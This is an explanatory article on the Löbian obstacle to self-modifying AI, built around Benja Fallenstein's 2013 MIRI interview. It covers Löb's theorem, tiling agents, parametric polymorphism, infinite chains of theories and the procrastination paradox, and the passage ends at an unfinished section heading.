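# Benja Fallenstein's 2013 interview on the Löbian obstacle to self-modifying AI

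## The problem the interview explains: an agent that cannot approve its equal

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying AI. An AI that acts only when it can prove its action is good cannot prove that building a second AI with the same reasoning and goals is good, even though the plan looks harmless. The problem is named after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem explains the failure.

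On 4 August 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, published the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Fallenstein to explain the problem to outsiders. Fallenstein had a mathematics degree from Vienna, worked at Bristol University on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour, and studied AI questions outside work.

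Work on the problem was already under way before the interview. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had posed it in a talk on open problems. Fallenstein's *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012) quotes the talk, in which Yudkowsky asked how an AI could completely rewrite itself "without decreasing the amount of trust it had in math" each time. Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász met for a first workshop on logic and reflection in November 2012. MIRI (2013) then announced a second for April 2013, with Fallenstein among eight new participants. A third workshop, held from 8 to 14 July, covered the Löbian obstacle, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. The interview was published three weeks after it ended.

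Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had meanwhile put online an early draft of their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*; a later draft is dated October 2013. They say an agent "tiles" when it approves successors built like itself, which approve successors of their own, and so on without end. A successor is either a separate agent that the first one builds or the same agent after rewriting its own code. In the post announcing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky credits the November and April workshops with refining the research.

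In the interview, Fallenstein explains the problem and defends its relevance to real AI, but offers no solution. A year earlier, Fallenstein had posted a partial solution in which an agent proves safety for an unspecified number of steps.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein starts from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as good as humans at AI research improves itself, and the improved version does the same, in a runaway process. If that happens, the first version's goals matter only so far as they survive a very long series of rewrites. Fallenstein therefore proposes a toy model in which the AI is programmed to take an action only if it can prove that the action will lead to a "good" outcome.

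This rule blocks rewrites that would give the AI bad goals, since the AI cannot prove that they lead to good outcomes. One would also expect it to allow harmless rewrites, because the new version will act only on a proof that the outcome is good by the same standard, so whatever it does will be fine.

An example small enough to check by hand illustrates this reasoning. An agent's environment has two registers, each of which can hold a number. The agent earns 20 dollars if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, as 2 and 6 do. It earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses 1,000 dollars for any other pair. Suppose the agent considers building a successor to fill the registers instead of doing it itself. Parent and successor use the same formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. The parent would like to reason as follows.

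1. The successor writes numbers a and b only if it has found a proof in T that a and b have the sum 8 and the product 12.
2. So if the successor writes a and b, then T proves that a and b have the sum 8 and the product 12.
3. So if the successor writes a and b, they do have the sum 8 and the product 12.
4. So building the successor leads either to 20 dollars or, if it finds no proof, to nothing. It never leads to a loss.

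The parent can establish the first two lines by reading the successor's source code, and the fourth follows from the third. According to MIRI's interview, the argument fails at the step from line 2 to line 3, from "it has proved the action good" to "the action is good". Fallenstein grants that this step looks perfectly reasonable. The designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the AI a different system, so it seems the AI should trust them too.

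*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more general version of this situation. The agent has a default action and a clever component that nobody fully trusts, which may suggest a different action only if it also supplies a formal proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default action. The designers can see that this agent does at least as well as the default, provided that T proves only true things. The agent cannot use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design, because T cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

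### Why no such system can vouch for itself

To see why, we need a system that can express claims about its own proofs. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which consists of the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of induction. PA's statements are only about numbers, but a proof is a string of symbols, and a fixed code turns any string into a number. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and PA can express such calculations, so there is a formula of arithmetic that is true of a number exactly when that number encodes a provable sentence. □C stands for the arithmetical claim that T proves C. A program's source code is also a string, so an agent can reason in T about what a successor will do.

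The principle that the parent needs is then a list of claims, one for each statement C:

□C → C ("if T proves C, then C").

This list is the soundness schema for T. With it, the parent could infer line 3 from line 2, whatever numbers the successor might pick.

Löb discovered what follows from adopting the schema while answering a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. His theorem is more general. If T is at least as strong as PA and proves □S → S for some sentence S, then T already proves S. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, introduces the proof through a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. The argument uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists.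 This is what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which makes the argument valid.

It relies on three facts about provability. First, whenever T proves A, T also proves □A, because one can exhibit and check the proof. Second, T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. Third, T proves that if A is provable, then □A is provable too. The diagonal lemma also supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that T proves □S → S. Then each line below is a theorem of T.

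1. L ↔ (□L → S). L amounts to "if L is provable, then S".
2. L → (□L → S). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → S)). Line 2 is a theorem, so its provability is a theorem as well.
4. □L → □(□L → S). Proofs combine, so a proof of L would yield a proof of "if L is provable, then S".
5. □L → (□□L → □S). They combine once more: if L is provable, and it is also provable that L is provable, then S is provable.
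6. □L → □□L. If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
7. □L → □S. By lines 5 and 6, if L is provable, S is provable.
8. □S → S. This is the supposition.
9. □L → S. By lines 7 and 8, if L is provable, then S.
10. L. Line 9 is exactly what L amounts to, so T has now proved L.
11. □L. L is a theorem, so its provability is a theorem.
12. S. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines can be derived for any S, true or false. Only line 8 adds an assumption about S, which is an instance of the soundness schema.

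Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case. Let S be a contradiction, say 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves that statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. So a system of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem leaves the parent agent only the instances of the schema where T already proves C, and in those cases the parent doesn't need to trust the successor. For example, T proves "if T proves that 2 and 6 are right, then 2 and 6 are right" only because T proves that 2 and 6 are right. For the pair 1 and 1, the parent can immediately prove that 1 + 1 is not 8, but it cannot prove that T contains no proof of 1 + 1 = 8, since that would amount to proving T consistent. So it cannot rule out that the successor will one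 day find such a proof, write 1 and 1, and lose 1,000 dollars.

Adding the schema as an extra axiom makes things worse. One can write down a system T that contains the soundness schema for T itself, but by Löb's theorem it proves every statement, including that 1 and 1 earn the reward. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in their setting, such a T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so an agent running on it would accept any suggestion.

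Without the schema, the agent errs in the opposite direction by rejecting changes that its designers can see are harmless. It stays as it is rather than adopting bad goals or building dangerous machines.

It is unsurprising that the designers can see something the agent cannot prove. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel said that anyone who perceives that a set of axioms is correct has a mathematical insight that doesn't follow from those axioms. The designers' confidence in T is an insight of this kind. They can give it to the agent as a new axiom, but the agent then reasons in a stronger system, which it cannot prove correct either.

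### Trusting something weaker

Confidence can be added one layer at a time without creating an inconsistency. In an August 2012 forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein defines a sequence of systems that does this. PA(0) is Peano Arithmetic. PA(n+1) is PA(n) plus the soundness schema for PA(n), which consists of "if PA(n) proves C, then C" for every statement C. No system in the sequence includes the soundness schema for itself.

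The program AI(n) takes another program p, searches an enormous but finite list of theorems of PA(n), and accepts p if "p is safe" is among them. "Safe" covers what p does, what any program accepted by p does, and so on down the line. AI(7) accepts AI(6) because PA(7) can prove that AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe, and by the axioms that PA(7) adds, whatever PA(6) proves is true. The same argument fails when AI(7) evaluates a copy of itself, since PA(7) has no axiom leading from "PA(7) proves that p is safe" to "p is safe".

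A line of agents can start at AI(7), which hands over to AI(6), and so on. After seven handovers it reaches AI(0), which Fallenstein says "has run out of math to believe in". Fallenstein and Soares build the same sequence on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and also get seven rewrites when they start from the seventh level. They call the result not particularly satisfactory.

Starting much higher, at PA(1,000,000,000,000), would allow a trillion handovers, but that number is fixed in advance, and each heir still reasons in a weaker system than its parent: PA(n+1) proves that PA(n) is consistent, which PA(n) does not prove. Yudkowsky's question was meant to rule out this loss of trust at every rewrite. The agent may also run out of levels without rewriting itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves its code alone is still choosing which agent will act next, and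 needs the same kind of justification for that choice, so it uses up a level just by continuing to run.

Continuing the ladder past the whole numbers along the ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite, doesn't help either. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and PA(ω) combines the axioms of every PA(n). An agent using PA(ω) can approve a successor that uses PA(n) for any whole number n. But it has to choose a particular n, and the line then has n handovers left. Starting at ω + ω gives the line a second choice, since it can descend to ω + 5, take five steps to ω, and then pick another whole number, however large. The line still ends, because ordinals are defined so that any strictly descending sequence of them is finite. The textbook chapter describes a similar climb from ZFC that adds a consistency statement at each stage, and Gödel's theorem applies again at every stage that still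 has a mechanically checkable list of axioms.

### Three demands that produce the obstacle together

Löb's theorem gets in the way of the kind of approval Yudkowsky and Fallenstein want a parent machine to give its successor, though it does not rule out approval altogether. They want the parent to approve the successor without having to foresee its exact actions, the successor to be built like the parent, and the parent to judge self-modification by the same standard as any other action.

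In the register example, a parent could use foresight. It could run the successor's search itself, see that the successor will write 2 and 6, and check the sum and the product. This would prove directly that the outcome is good, without relying on the soundness of T. In a comment under Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky accepts that this works quite widely, since a parent that knows its child's exact strategy for all relevant situations will trust the child. But if a parent can work out everything its child will do, the child is no smarter than the parent, and the case of interest is an agent that builds another with more memory and faster processors.

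Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule, the Vingean principle (after the novelist Vernor Vinge), under which the parent may reason about "all actions the successor might take" but not go through them one at a time. A parent that checks case by case can only approve successors far smaller than itself, because the number of cases grows so quickly. A successor with 20 on-off sensors can receive about a million different inputs, and every further sensor doubles that number, even without counting the successor's possible actions or the states of the world.

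The ladder gives up the demand for likeness. A parent on a higher rung can approve a child without foreseeing its actions, but the child believes less than the parent. There is another way to give up likeness. Suppose the successor adds and multiplies its two numbers before it touches the registers, and acts only if the results are 8 and 12. PA proves that this procedure gives right answers, so the parent can approve it without appealing to soundness. But the successor's rule covers only two registers, while the parent's covered anything it could prove good, so the successor cannot approve successors of its own.

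That leaves the common standard for all actions. A program can use a technique called quining to contain a description of its own source code, so it can include a special rule to accept any program identical to itself. Fallenstein notes that such a program would accept copies of itself forever, but doubts that this leads to interesting self-modification. Wei Dai extended the idea to a program that accepts versions of itself that are faster, more compact or search longer for proofs, provided it can prove them equivalent in the right way. In both cases the Löbian difficulty disappears, because the program never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor proved it.

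It isn't obvious which demand these programs give up. Yudkowsky's comment about foresight suggests that they work only where the parent could have computed the child's behaviour anyway. Another commenter replied with a counterexample, a version of Fallenstein's test problem in which successive programs get more running time and face inputs that take longer to decode. The first program can compute the behaviour of at most finitely many of its descendants, yet the quining solution still works. The counterexample looks right, and it means that quining can meet the demand about foresight.

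The special clause fails the demand for a single standard because it covers only the rewriting of code. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent uses ordinary physical actions to build a copy of itself out of transistors in the outside world. The clause does not cover those actions, so the agent would accept a copy made by rewriting its code but have no grounds for accepting a computer it had built to run the same code. The agent would also need a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, with more mathematical trust on the inside than on the outside, and it could no longer choose all its actions simply by their predicted consequences. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, by contrast, an action specifies both what the agent does to the world and what state the agent is in afterwards, so moving a robot arm and replacing its own code are choices of the same type.

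## Fallenstein's workaround: proving safety for an unspecified number of steps

### A game with three moves

In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein tried the workaround on a game against Professor Quirrell, a teacher from the Harry Potter books. The player starts with a score of one. Quirrell opens each round by choosing a computer program and showing its source code. In the first round, the player can take the winnings and end the game, double down (which doubles the score and starts another round), or self-destruct and lose everything. In each later round, the program from the previous round looks at Quirrell's new program and chooses the move in the player's place.

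Quirrell will cause self-destruction if he can. So the player should accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs meeting these same two conditions. Always taking the winnings is safe, but it leaves the score at one.

Quirrell represents the part of an AI that suggests rewrites by unreliable guesswork, and the program in charge has to judge each suggestion. Fallenstein wanted to isolate one part of the self-modification problem: making sure that a rewrite doesn't wreck the AI's values later. The game leaves out comparing how well the AI would do with and without the rewrite. Programs in the game are either safe or unsafe, and they have no other decisions to make.

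The workaround defines a program as safe for n steps if no chain of at most n moves starting with that program ends in self-destruction. Every program is therefore safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for n + 1 steps if it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for n steps. Fixing n in advance would not be enough, because an agent that required only 150 safe steps could accept a program that self-destructs on the 151st.

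### One set of axioms for every level

In the sequence PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), ..., each system can prove the consistency only of the ones below it. Fallenstein's idea was to write a single system that can be interpreted as being at any level. The idea's name, parametric polymorphism, comes from type theory. In Church's simple theory of types, every function has a fixed input type, so no function can take itself as input. Polymorphic versions let one definition work for many types. The identity function, which returns its input, can then take itself as input, because the two occurrences have different types.

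The corrected proof, in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, adds a constant symbol K to the language of PA. K stands for a whole number that nobody specifies. The new system, which Fallenstein calls PPT for "parametric polymorphism trick", consists of PA plus one axiom for each statement C:

If K > 0 and PPT proves C, then C holds with K replaced by K − 1.

For example, when K > 0, a proof in PPT that a program is safe for K steps guarantees that it is safe for K − 1 steps.

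Fallenstein shows by induction that all these axioms are true, whatever whole number K stands for.

1. Let K stand for 0. Every added axiom begins "if 0 > 0", which is false, so the axiom is true but has no content.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when K stands for n. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, so every theorem of PPT is also true when K stands for n.
3. Now let K stand for n + 1, and take any statement C that PPT proves. By line 2, C is true when K stands for n.
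4. Replacing K by K − 1 in C, with K standing for n + 1, gives a statement about n. It amounts to C with K standing for n, which is true. So the axiom for C is true when K stands for n + 1.

The step from line 3 to line 4 works because "PPT proves C" means the same thing however K is interpreted. It is a claim about strings of symbols, and the axiom refers to C there only by its code number, which doesn't contain K even if C does.

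Fallenstein needed several attempts to find a correct proof. The system in the first post included the principle that whatever PA(K) proves is true, and the proof relied on a function that replaced K with a definite numeral, such as 7. At one point Fallenstein applied this function to the expression K − 1, which has no definite value. A commenter's question about a later step led to the discovery of the mistake, and Fallenstein marked the proof as broken. The first repair used the axioms above, but only for complete statements. An agent has to reason about every program it might be shown, so it needs the axiom in the form "for every p, if K > 0 and PPT proves that p is safe for K steps, then p is safe for K − 1 steps". The version of 22 August 2012 allows C to contain a variable such as p, and the same induction shows that these axioms are true. From here on, PPT means this final version.

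### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

The new axioms look dangerously similar to the soundness schema. Marcello Herreshoff pointed to the statement 0 = 1, which doesn't change when K is replaced by K − 1 because it doesn't mention K. The axiom for this statement is "if K > 0 and PPT proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Without the condition K > 0, PPT could prove 0 = 1 from this axiom by Löb's theorem.

PPT cannot get rid of the condition, because it cannot prove K > 0. All its theorems are true when K stands for 0, and "0 > 0" is false.

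Putting the condition K > 0 inside the statement doesn't make Löb's theorem apply. Let S be "if K > 0, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem applies to S only if PPT proves "if PPT proves S, then S". But the axiom for S lowers K by one, so PPT gets only "if PPT proves S, then, if K > 1, 0 = 1". This is weaker because it doesn't cover the case K = 1.

Specifying K doesn't help either. Adding the axiom K = 12 to PPT gives a new, stronger system that proves PPT consistent, just as PA(1) proves PA(0) consistent. But the new system's axioms still refer to proofs in PPT.

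PPT avoids inconsistency by being weak. It proves a statement that doesn't mention K only if plain PA does. Replacing K with 0 throughout a PPT proof of such a statement turns every added axiom into a triviality that PA can prove and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

### How the agent approves itself

Fallenstein's agent works like AI(n), but its list holds theorems of PPT. The agent accepts p if "p is safe for K steps" is on the list, and otherwise takes the winnings. When Quirrell offers the agent a copy of itself, PPT can prove the following.

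1. The agent never self-destructs, and if it accepts a program p, then PPT proves "p is safe for K steps". Both facts can be read off the source code.
2. If K > 0, any program that PPT proves safe for K steps really is safe for K − 1. This is one of the added axioms.
3. So if K > 0, the agent accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps.
4. A program that never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps is itself safe for K steps. If K = 0, there is nothing to show.
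5. So the agent is safe for K steps.

Line 5 is the theorem the agent is looking for, so it accepts the copy. The proof is short and doesn't simulate the agent's search. It also works for a successor that searches a much longer list, since line 1 relies only on the fact that a proof exists. The agent can therefore approve a successor that will find proofs the agent could never find itself.

Suppose K stands for 3, and the original agent accepts a first copy, which accepts a second, which accepts a third. The original is safe for 3 steps if the first copy is safe for 2. PPT has proved the first copy "safe for K steps", and the added axiom allows the original to use this with K lowered to 2. The first copy is safe for 2 steps if the second is safe for 1, and the second is safe for 1 step if the third is safe for 0. The third is safe for 0 steps because every program is.

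The reasoning goes down three levels, as it would if AI(3) handed over to AI(2), then AI(1), then AI(0). But here all the copies have the same source code and axioms, so the third copy can prove the same theorems as the original, and only the number we assign to K goes down.

Someone outside the system can let K stand for any whole number. If the agent accepts p, then PPT proves "p is safe for K steps", and by the induction this is true for every such K. If some chain of rewrites starting with p ended in self-destruction on the millionth move, p would not be safe for a million steps, and the theorem would be false for K = 1,000,000. The same argument applies to any other number, so no chain of rewrites, however long, ends in self-destruction.

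### What the agent gives up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff name two drawbacks of this approach in their tiling paper. One is that the agent reasons as if its horizon were finite. The designers can conclude that it is safe for any number of steps, but the agent proves safety only for K steps. Asking it to prove "p is safe for n steps, for every n" wouldn't help. That statement doesn't contain K, so PPT proves it only if PA does.

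The other drawback is that the agent may ignore a theorem proved by an identical machine outside itself. If such a machine announces that it has proved, in PPT, "opening this valve is safe for K steps", the agent can conclude only that, if K > 0, opening the valve is safe for K − 1 steps. The agent's rule requires safety for K steps, so it has to find the proof again or leave the valve shut. Losing a step does no harm in a handover, because the handover itself uses up one step. But opening the valve now doesn't use up a step, so the agent can't act on the other machine's proof, even though that machine's reasoning is exactly as good as its own.

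This is a real defect and not just an untidiness, because it breaks the demand for a single standard.

Fallenstein had different doubts. The proof's heavy reliance on the game's division into rounds seemed inelegant, and it was unclear whether the idea would extend to an agent that maximises expected utility.

### The workaround in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a related idea in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The system can replace itself, including the part that decides on replacements, but only with an update that comes with a proof of safety. Verifying the first version requires inferring "the update is safe" from "there is a proof that the update is safe", and later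 versions need to be able to make the same inference.

Fallenstein and Kumar work with a copy of HOL defined inside HOL. To show that whatever the inner copy proves is true, they construct a universe of sets in which the inner copy's axioms hold. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot do this without an extra assumption, so they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by merging a smaller number of smaller sets. The assumption justifies trust only once, because proofs in the inner copy cannot use it too.

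To repeat the step, Fallenstein and Kumar assume a nest of such cardinals, one inside the next, and replace K with a variable t. An update must come with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested cardinals, then the update is safe for t further updates. From this, they derive in outer HOL that if there are t + 1 nested cardinals, the update is safe for t further updates. The extra cardinal is acceptable because the system installing the update needs to be safe for t + 1 updates, which requires its successor to be safe for only t. The argument still requires the assumption that nests of every finite depth exist. A Mahlo cardinal, which is a still larger infinity, guarantees this, and set theorists quite often assume one.

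The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof script. It proves the principle that a self-replacing system would need, but Fallenstein and Kumar left building such a system to future work. Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The project ran into difficulties that the theory had not suggested, and the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, in which one definition covers many types.

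Kumar's team then tried to build toy agents that use this method in Botworld, a simulated environment. In Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and learned what the proof and a prototype would take, but Kumar did not say that either was finished. Amin defends the underlying plan in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), arguing that progress in verification and large language models makes it worth revisiting systems that must supply a proof with every change to themselves.

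### Programs that recognise themselves

Wei Dai's program, from a comment on Fallenstein's first post, plays the same game without a special constant. Its setting m determines both the system it uses, PA(m), and how long it searches. It accepts a program p if it can prove that p never self-destructs and that whatever p accepts, Dai's program would also accept for some value of m.

At setting 3, the program accepts its own version at setting 4. The source code shows that this version never self-destructs, and Dai's program at setting 4 trivially accepts whatever this version accepts. The proof only compares what the two programs accept.

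In reply to Dai's comment, Yudkowsky objected to treating self-modification as a special case, though he thought programs that do so were worth exploring. The test that Fallenstein's agent uses contains no description of the agent's own code, so the agent would also accept a program by another author if PPT proved that program safe for K steps.

Fallenstein also found it limiting to demand that a successor do only what its parent would do, if the successor is supposed to be better. But when Dai asked for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve and self-recognition could not, Fallenstein had no example.

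### Proving that a proof will exist

Another commenter, Giles, suggested in 2012 that the agent should require a weaker safety condition. Giles called a program quasi-safe if it doesn't self-destruct at the start, PA proves that it doesn't after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't after two steps, and so on. In May 2025, James Payor revived the idea in *Working through a small tiling result*, using a simpler problem. A program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It should take the chocolate and accept a broad range of successors, and every later program in the line should take the chocolate too.

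Löb's theorem blocks the obvious approach. In that approach, a program is good if it and all its descendants take the chocolate, and an agent accepts a successor Y if the system T proves that Y is good. To approve itself, the agent would have to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y. For programs that refuse chocolate, this claim amounts to the consistency of T, which the theorem prevents the agent from proving.

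Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about what T proves, which the diagonal lemma allows. The agent accepts Y if T proves that Y is good in the new sense. To approve itself, it has to prove two things:

- It takes the chocolate. The source code shows this.
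- For every Y, if it accepts Y, then T proves that Y is good. Since it accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good, this says "if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good".

The second claim is trivially true, so the agent accepts itself. It never has to infer "Y is good" from "T proves that Y is good", because the designers make that inference. If they trust T, they can go from each parent to its child and conclude that the child really is good, and so takes the chocolate. Payor also shows that the new agent accepts the old agent and every successor the old agent accepted.

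Payor calls the solution brittle and gives an example of a harmless successor that the agent rejects. This successor accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, the extra layer makes no difference, because whenever T proves that a proof exists, one does. But to approve this successor, the agent would have to prove "if T proves that T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good". For a Y that refuses chocolate, this becomes "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it proves its own inconsistency, which no sound system does.

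Payor remarks that a bounded form of trust would deal with this example, and Fallenstein's axioms supply one. Suppose a successor in Quirrell's game accepts p if PPT proves that PPT proves "p is safe for K steps". If K > 0, one added axiom turns this into the claim that PPT proves "p is safe for K steps". K doesn't decrease in this step because it is inside a code number. A second axiom then gives "p is safe for K − 1 steps". This is enough for PPT to prove the successor safe for K steps, so Fallenstein's agent accepts the successor.

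## Other workarounds: an endless chain of theories, and probability in place of proof

### A chain with no last theory

The sequence PA(7), PA(6), ... eventually runs out because it has a last theory. Marcello Herreshoff proposed a chain that never ends, which appears in the tiling paper. Theory T(0) contains the soundness schema for T(1), T(1) contains it for T(2), and so on. An agent using T(0) could approve a successor using T(1), which could approve one using T(2). Because the chain has no last theory, every successor could approve another in the same way.

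The plain version of this chain is inconsistent. Let X be the statement "at least one theory in the chain is consistent", and add X to PA. The resulting system can prove the following.

1. Some theory in the chain, T(n), is consistent. This is X.
2. T(n) trusts T(n+1), so T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent, and therefore proves X.
3. T(n) contains PA and proves X, so it proves everything that PA + X proves.
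4. T(n) is consistent, so PA + X is consistent.

PA + X thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means PA proves that X is false. But T(0), which contains PA, proves X because it trusts T(1). T(0) therefore contradicts itself, as does every other theory in the chain.

Line 2 depends on PA's being able to prove, for all n at once, that T(n) trusts T(n+1). Herreshoff's repair takes this away by adding a condition to every axiom of trust. For each statement C, T(n) now has the axiom:

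If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then, if T(n+1) proves C, C is true.

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular number, such as 7, PA can prove that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. T(7) can then trust T(8) without the condition, so each agent can still approve the next. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

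*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains why the repaired chain is consistent, using a close relative of Herreshoff's chain. The argument starts by assuming, inside ZF, that ZF is inconsistent.

1. There is then a smallest number n that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The extra axioms of T(n) all begin with a false condition, so T(n) proves only what PA proves.
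2. T(n−1) is PA plus trust in PA, T(n−2) adds trust in that system, and so on up to T(0). This is the finite ladder again, and ZF can prove that every rung of it is consistent.
3. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent". Equivalently, ZF proves "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Suppose T(0) really is inconsistent. ZF can check the contradiction, so by line 3 ZF proves its own consistency, which means ZF is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T(0) is too. The theories further down are then also consistent, because if T(1) were inconsistent, T(0) would prove both that T(1) is consistent and that it isn't.

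Unfortunately, every theory in the repaired chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let S be the statement "every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves S. Each T(n) contains PA, so it proves that T(n+1) proves ZF inconsistent. T(n) can then prove by cases that ZF is inconsistent. If n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. If it doesn't, T(n) trusts T(n+1), so it accepts T(n+1)'s conclusion that ZF is inconsistent. This works for every n, so S holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

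The agent therefore believes that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, and that its line of trusting successors will end there. It can rule out any number it checks, but it never gives up the belief. This supposed number resembles the constant K in parametric polymorphism, since both give the agent a finite limit that it never reaches. But K can stand for an ordinary whole number, while a number encoding a contradiction doesn't exist if ZF is consistent. The mistaken belief can also affect what the agent does. If its goal were to make some program halt, it could start one that searches for a contradiction in ZF and consider the goal achieved.

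At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain without this defect. In their version, T(n) has an axiom stating only that T(n+1) is consistent, under the same condition on n (with ZFC in place of ZF). If ZFC is consistent, all of these axioms are true, so the theories prove only true statements.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough to guarantee that when a theory proves a calculation comes out right for every number, the claim is true. If T(n+1) proved a false claim of this kind, it could also prove that some number is a counterexample, so it would be inconsistent. In a computable world, "the world is not destroyed before time t, whatever t is" is such a claim, so Fallenstein's chain works for agents whose goal is that the world not be destroyed. The later theories are slightly weaker, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic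 ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

### The procrastination paradox

The goal "the button gets pressed at some time" does not have the required form, because no single moment can refute it. Fallenstein and Soares use it to show what goes wrong when an agent trusts its successors too much.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed once and doesn't care when. Each day it presses the button unless it finds a proof in T that not pressing it is at least as good. Suppose also that T contains its own soundness schema. On Monday, the agent can prove the following:

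1. If it leaves the button alone today, an agent with the same code will face the same choice on Tuesday.
2. Tuesday's agent will either press the button or have a proof in T that the button will get pressed even if it doesn't press it that day.
3. In the first case the button gets pressed. In the second it also gets pressed, because whatever T proves is true.
4. So leaving the button alone today is as good as pressing it.

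The agent leaves the button alone. On Tuesday its successor finds the same proof and does the same, and nobody ever presses the button.

The paradoxical reasoning requires only that each agent trust the next one enough, so it doesn't depend on the inconsistency of a theory with its own soundness schema. It also works in Herreshoff's repaired chain, where Monday's agent uses T(0), Tuesday's uses T(1), and so on. Each agent can trust the next one's theory, so every agent can justify waiting. T(0) proves that someone will press the button, which is false but compatible with the theory's other false claim. If the line reached an agent that couldn't trust its successor, that agent would have to press the button.

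An agent using plain ZFC cannot complete line 3, so it presses the button on Monday. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Their own partial solution uses the sound chain but changes the goal. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards are discounted so that the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. The required proof now compares an action's total discounted reward with the default's.

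This claim compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a list of finite checks. For all numbers m and k, the reward from the action up to step m, plus the total weight of all later steps, must be at least the default's reward up to step k. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, each check is a calculation, so the claim has the form the sound chain can handle.

The agent can then justify an endless series of rewrites using theories that prove only true statements. Discounting can also give it a reason not to wait, because if it earns a reward at every step from the moment the button is pressed, it loses some reward with each delay. But the solution doesn't cover the original goal, a task that must be done once, at any time, and Fallenstein and Soares leave a fully satisfying answer as an open problem.

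### Changing the logic

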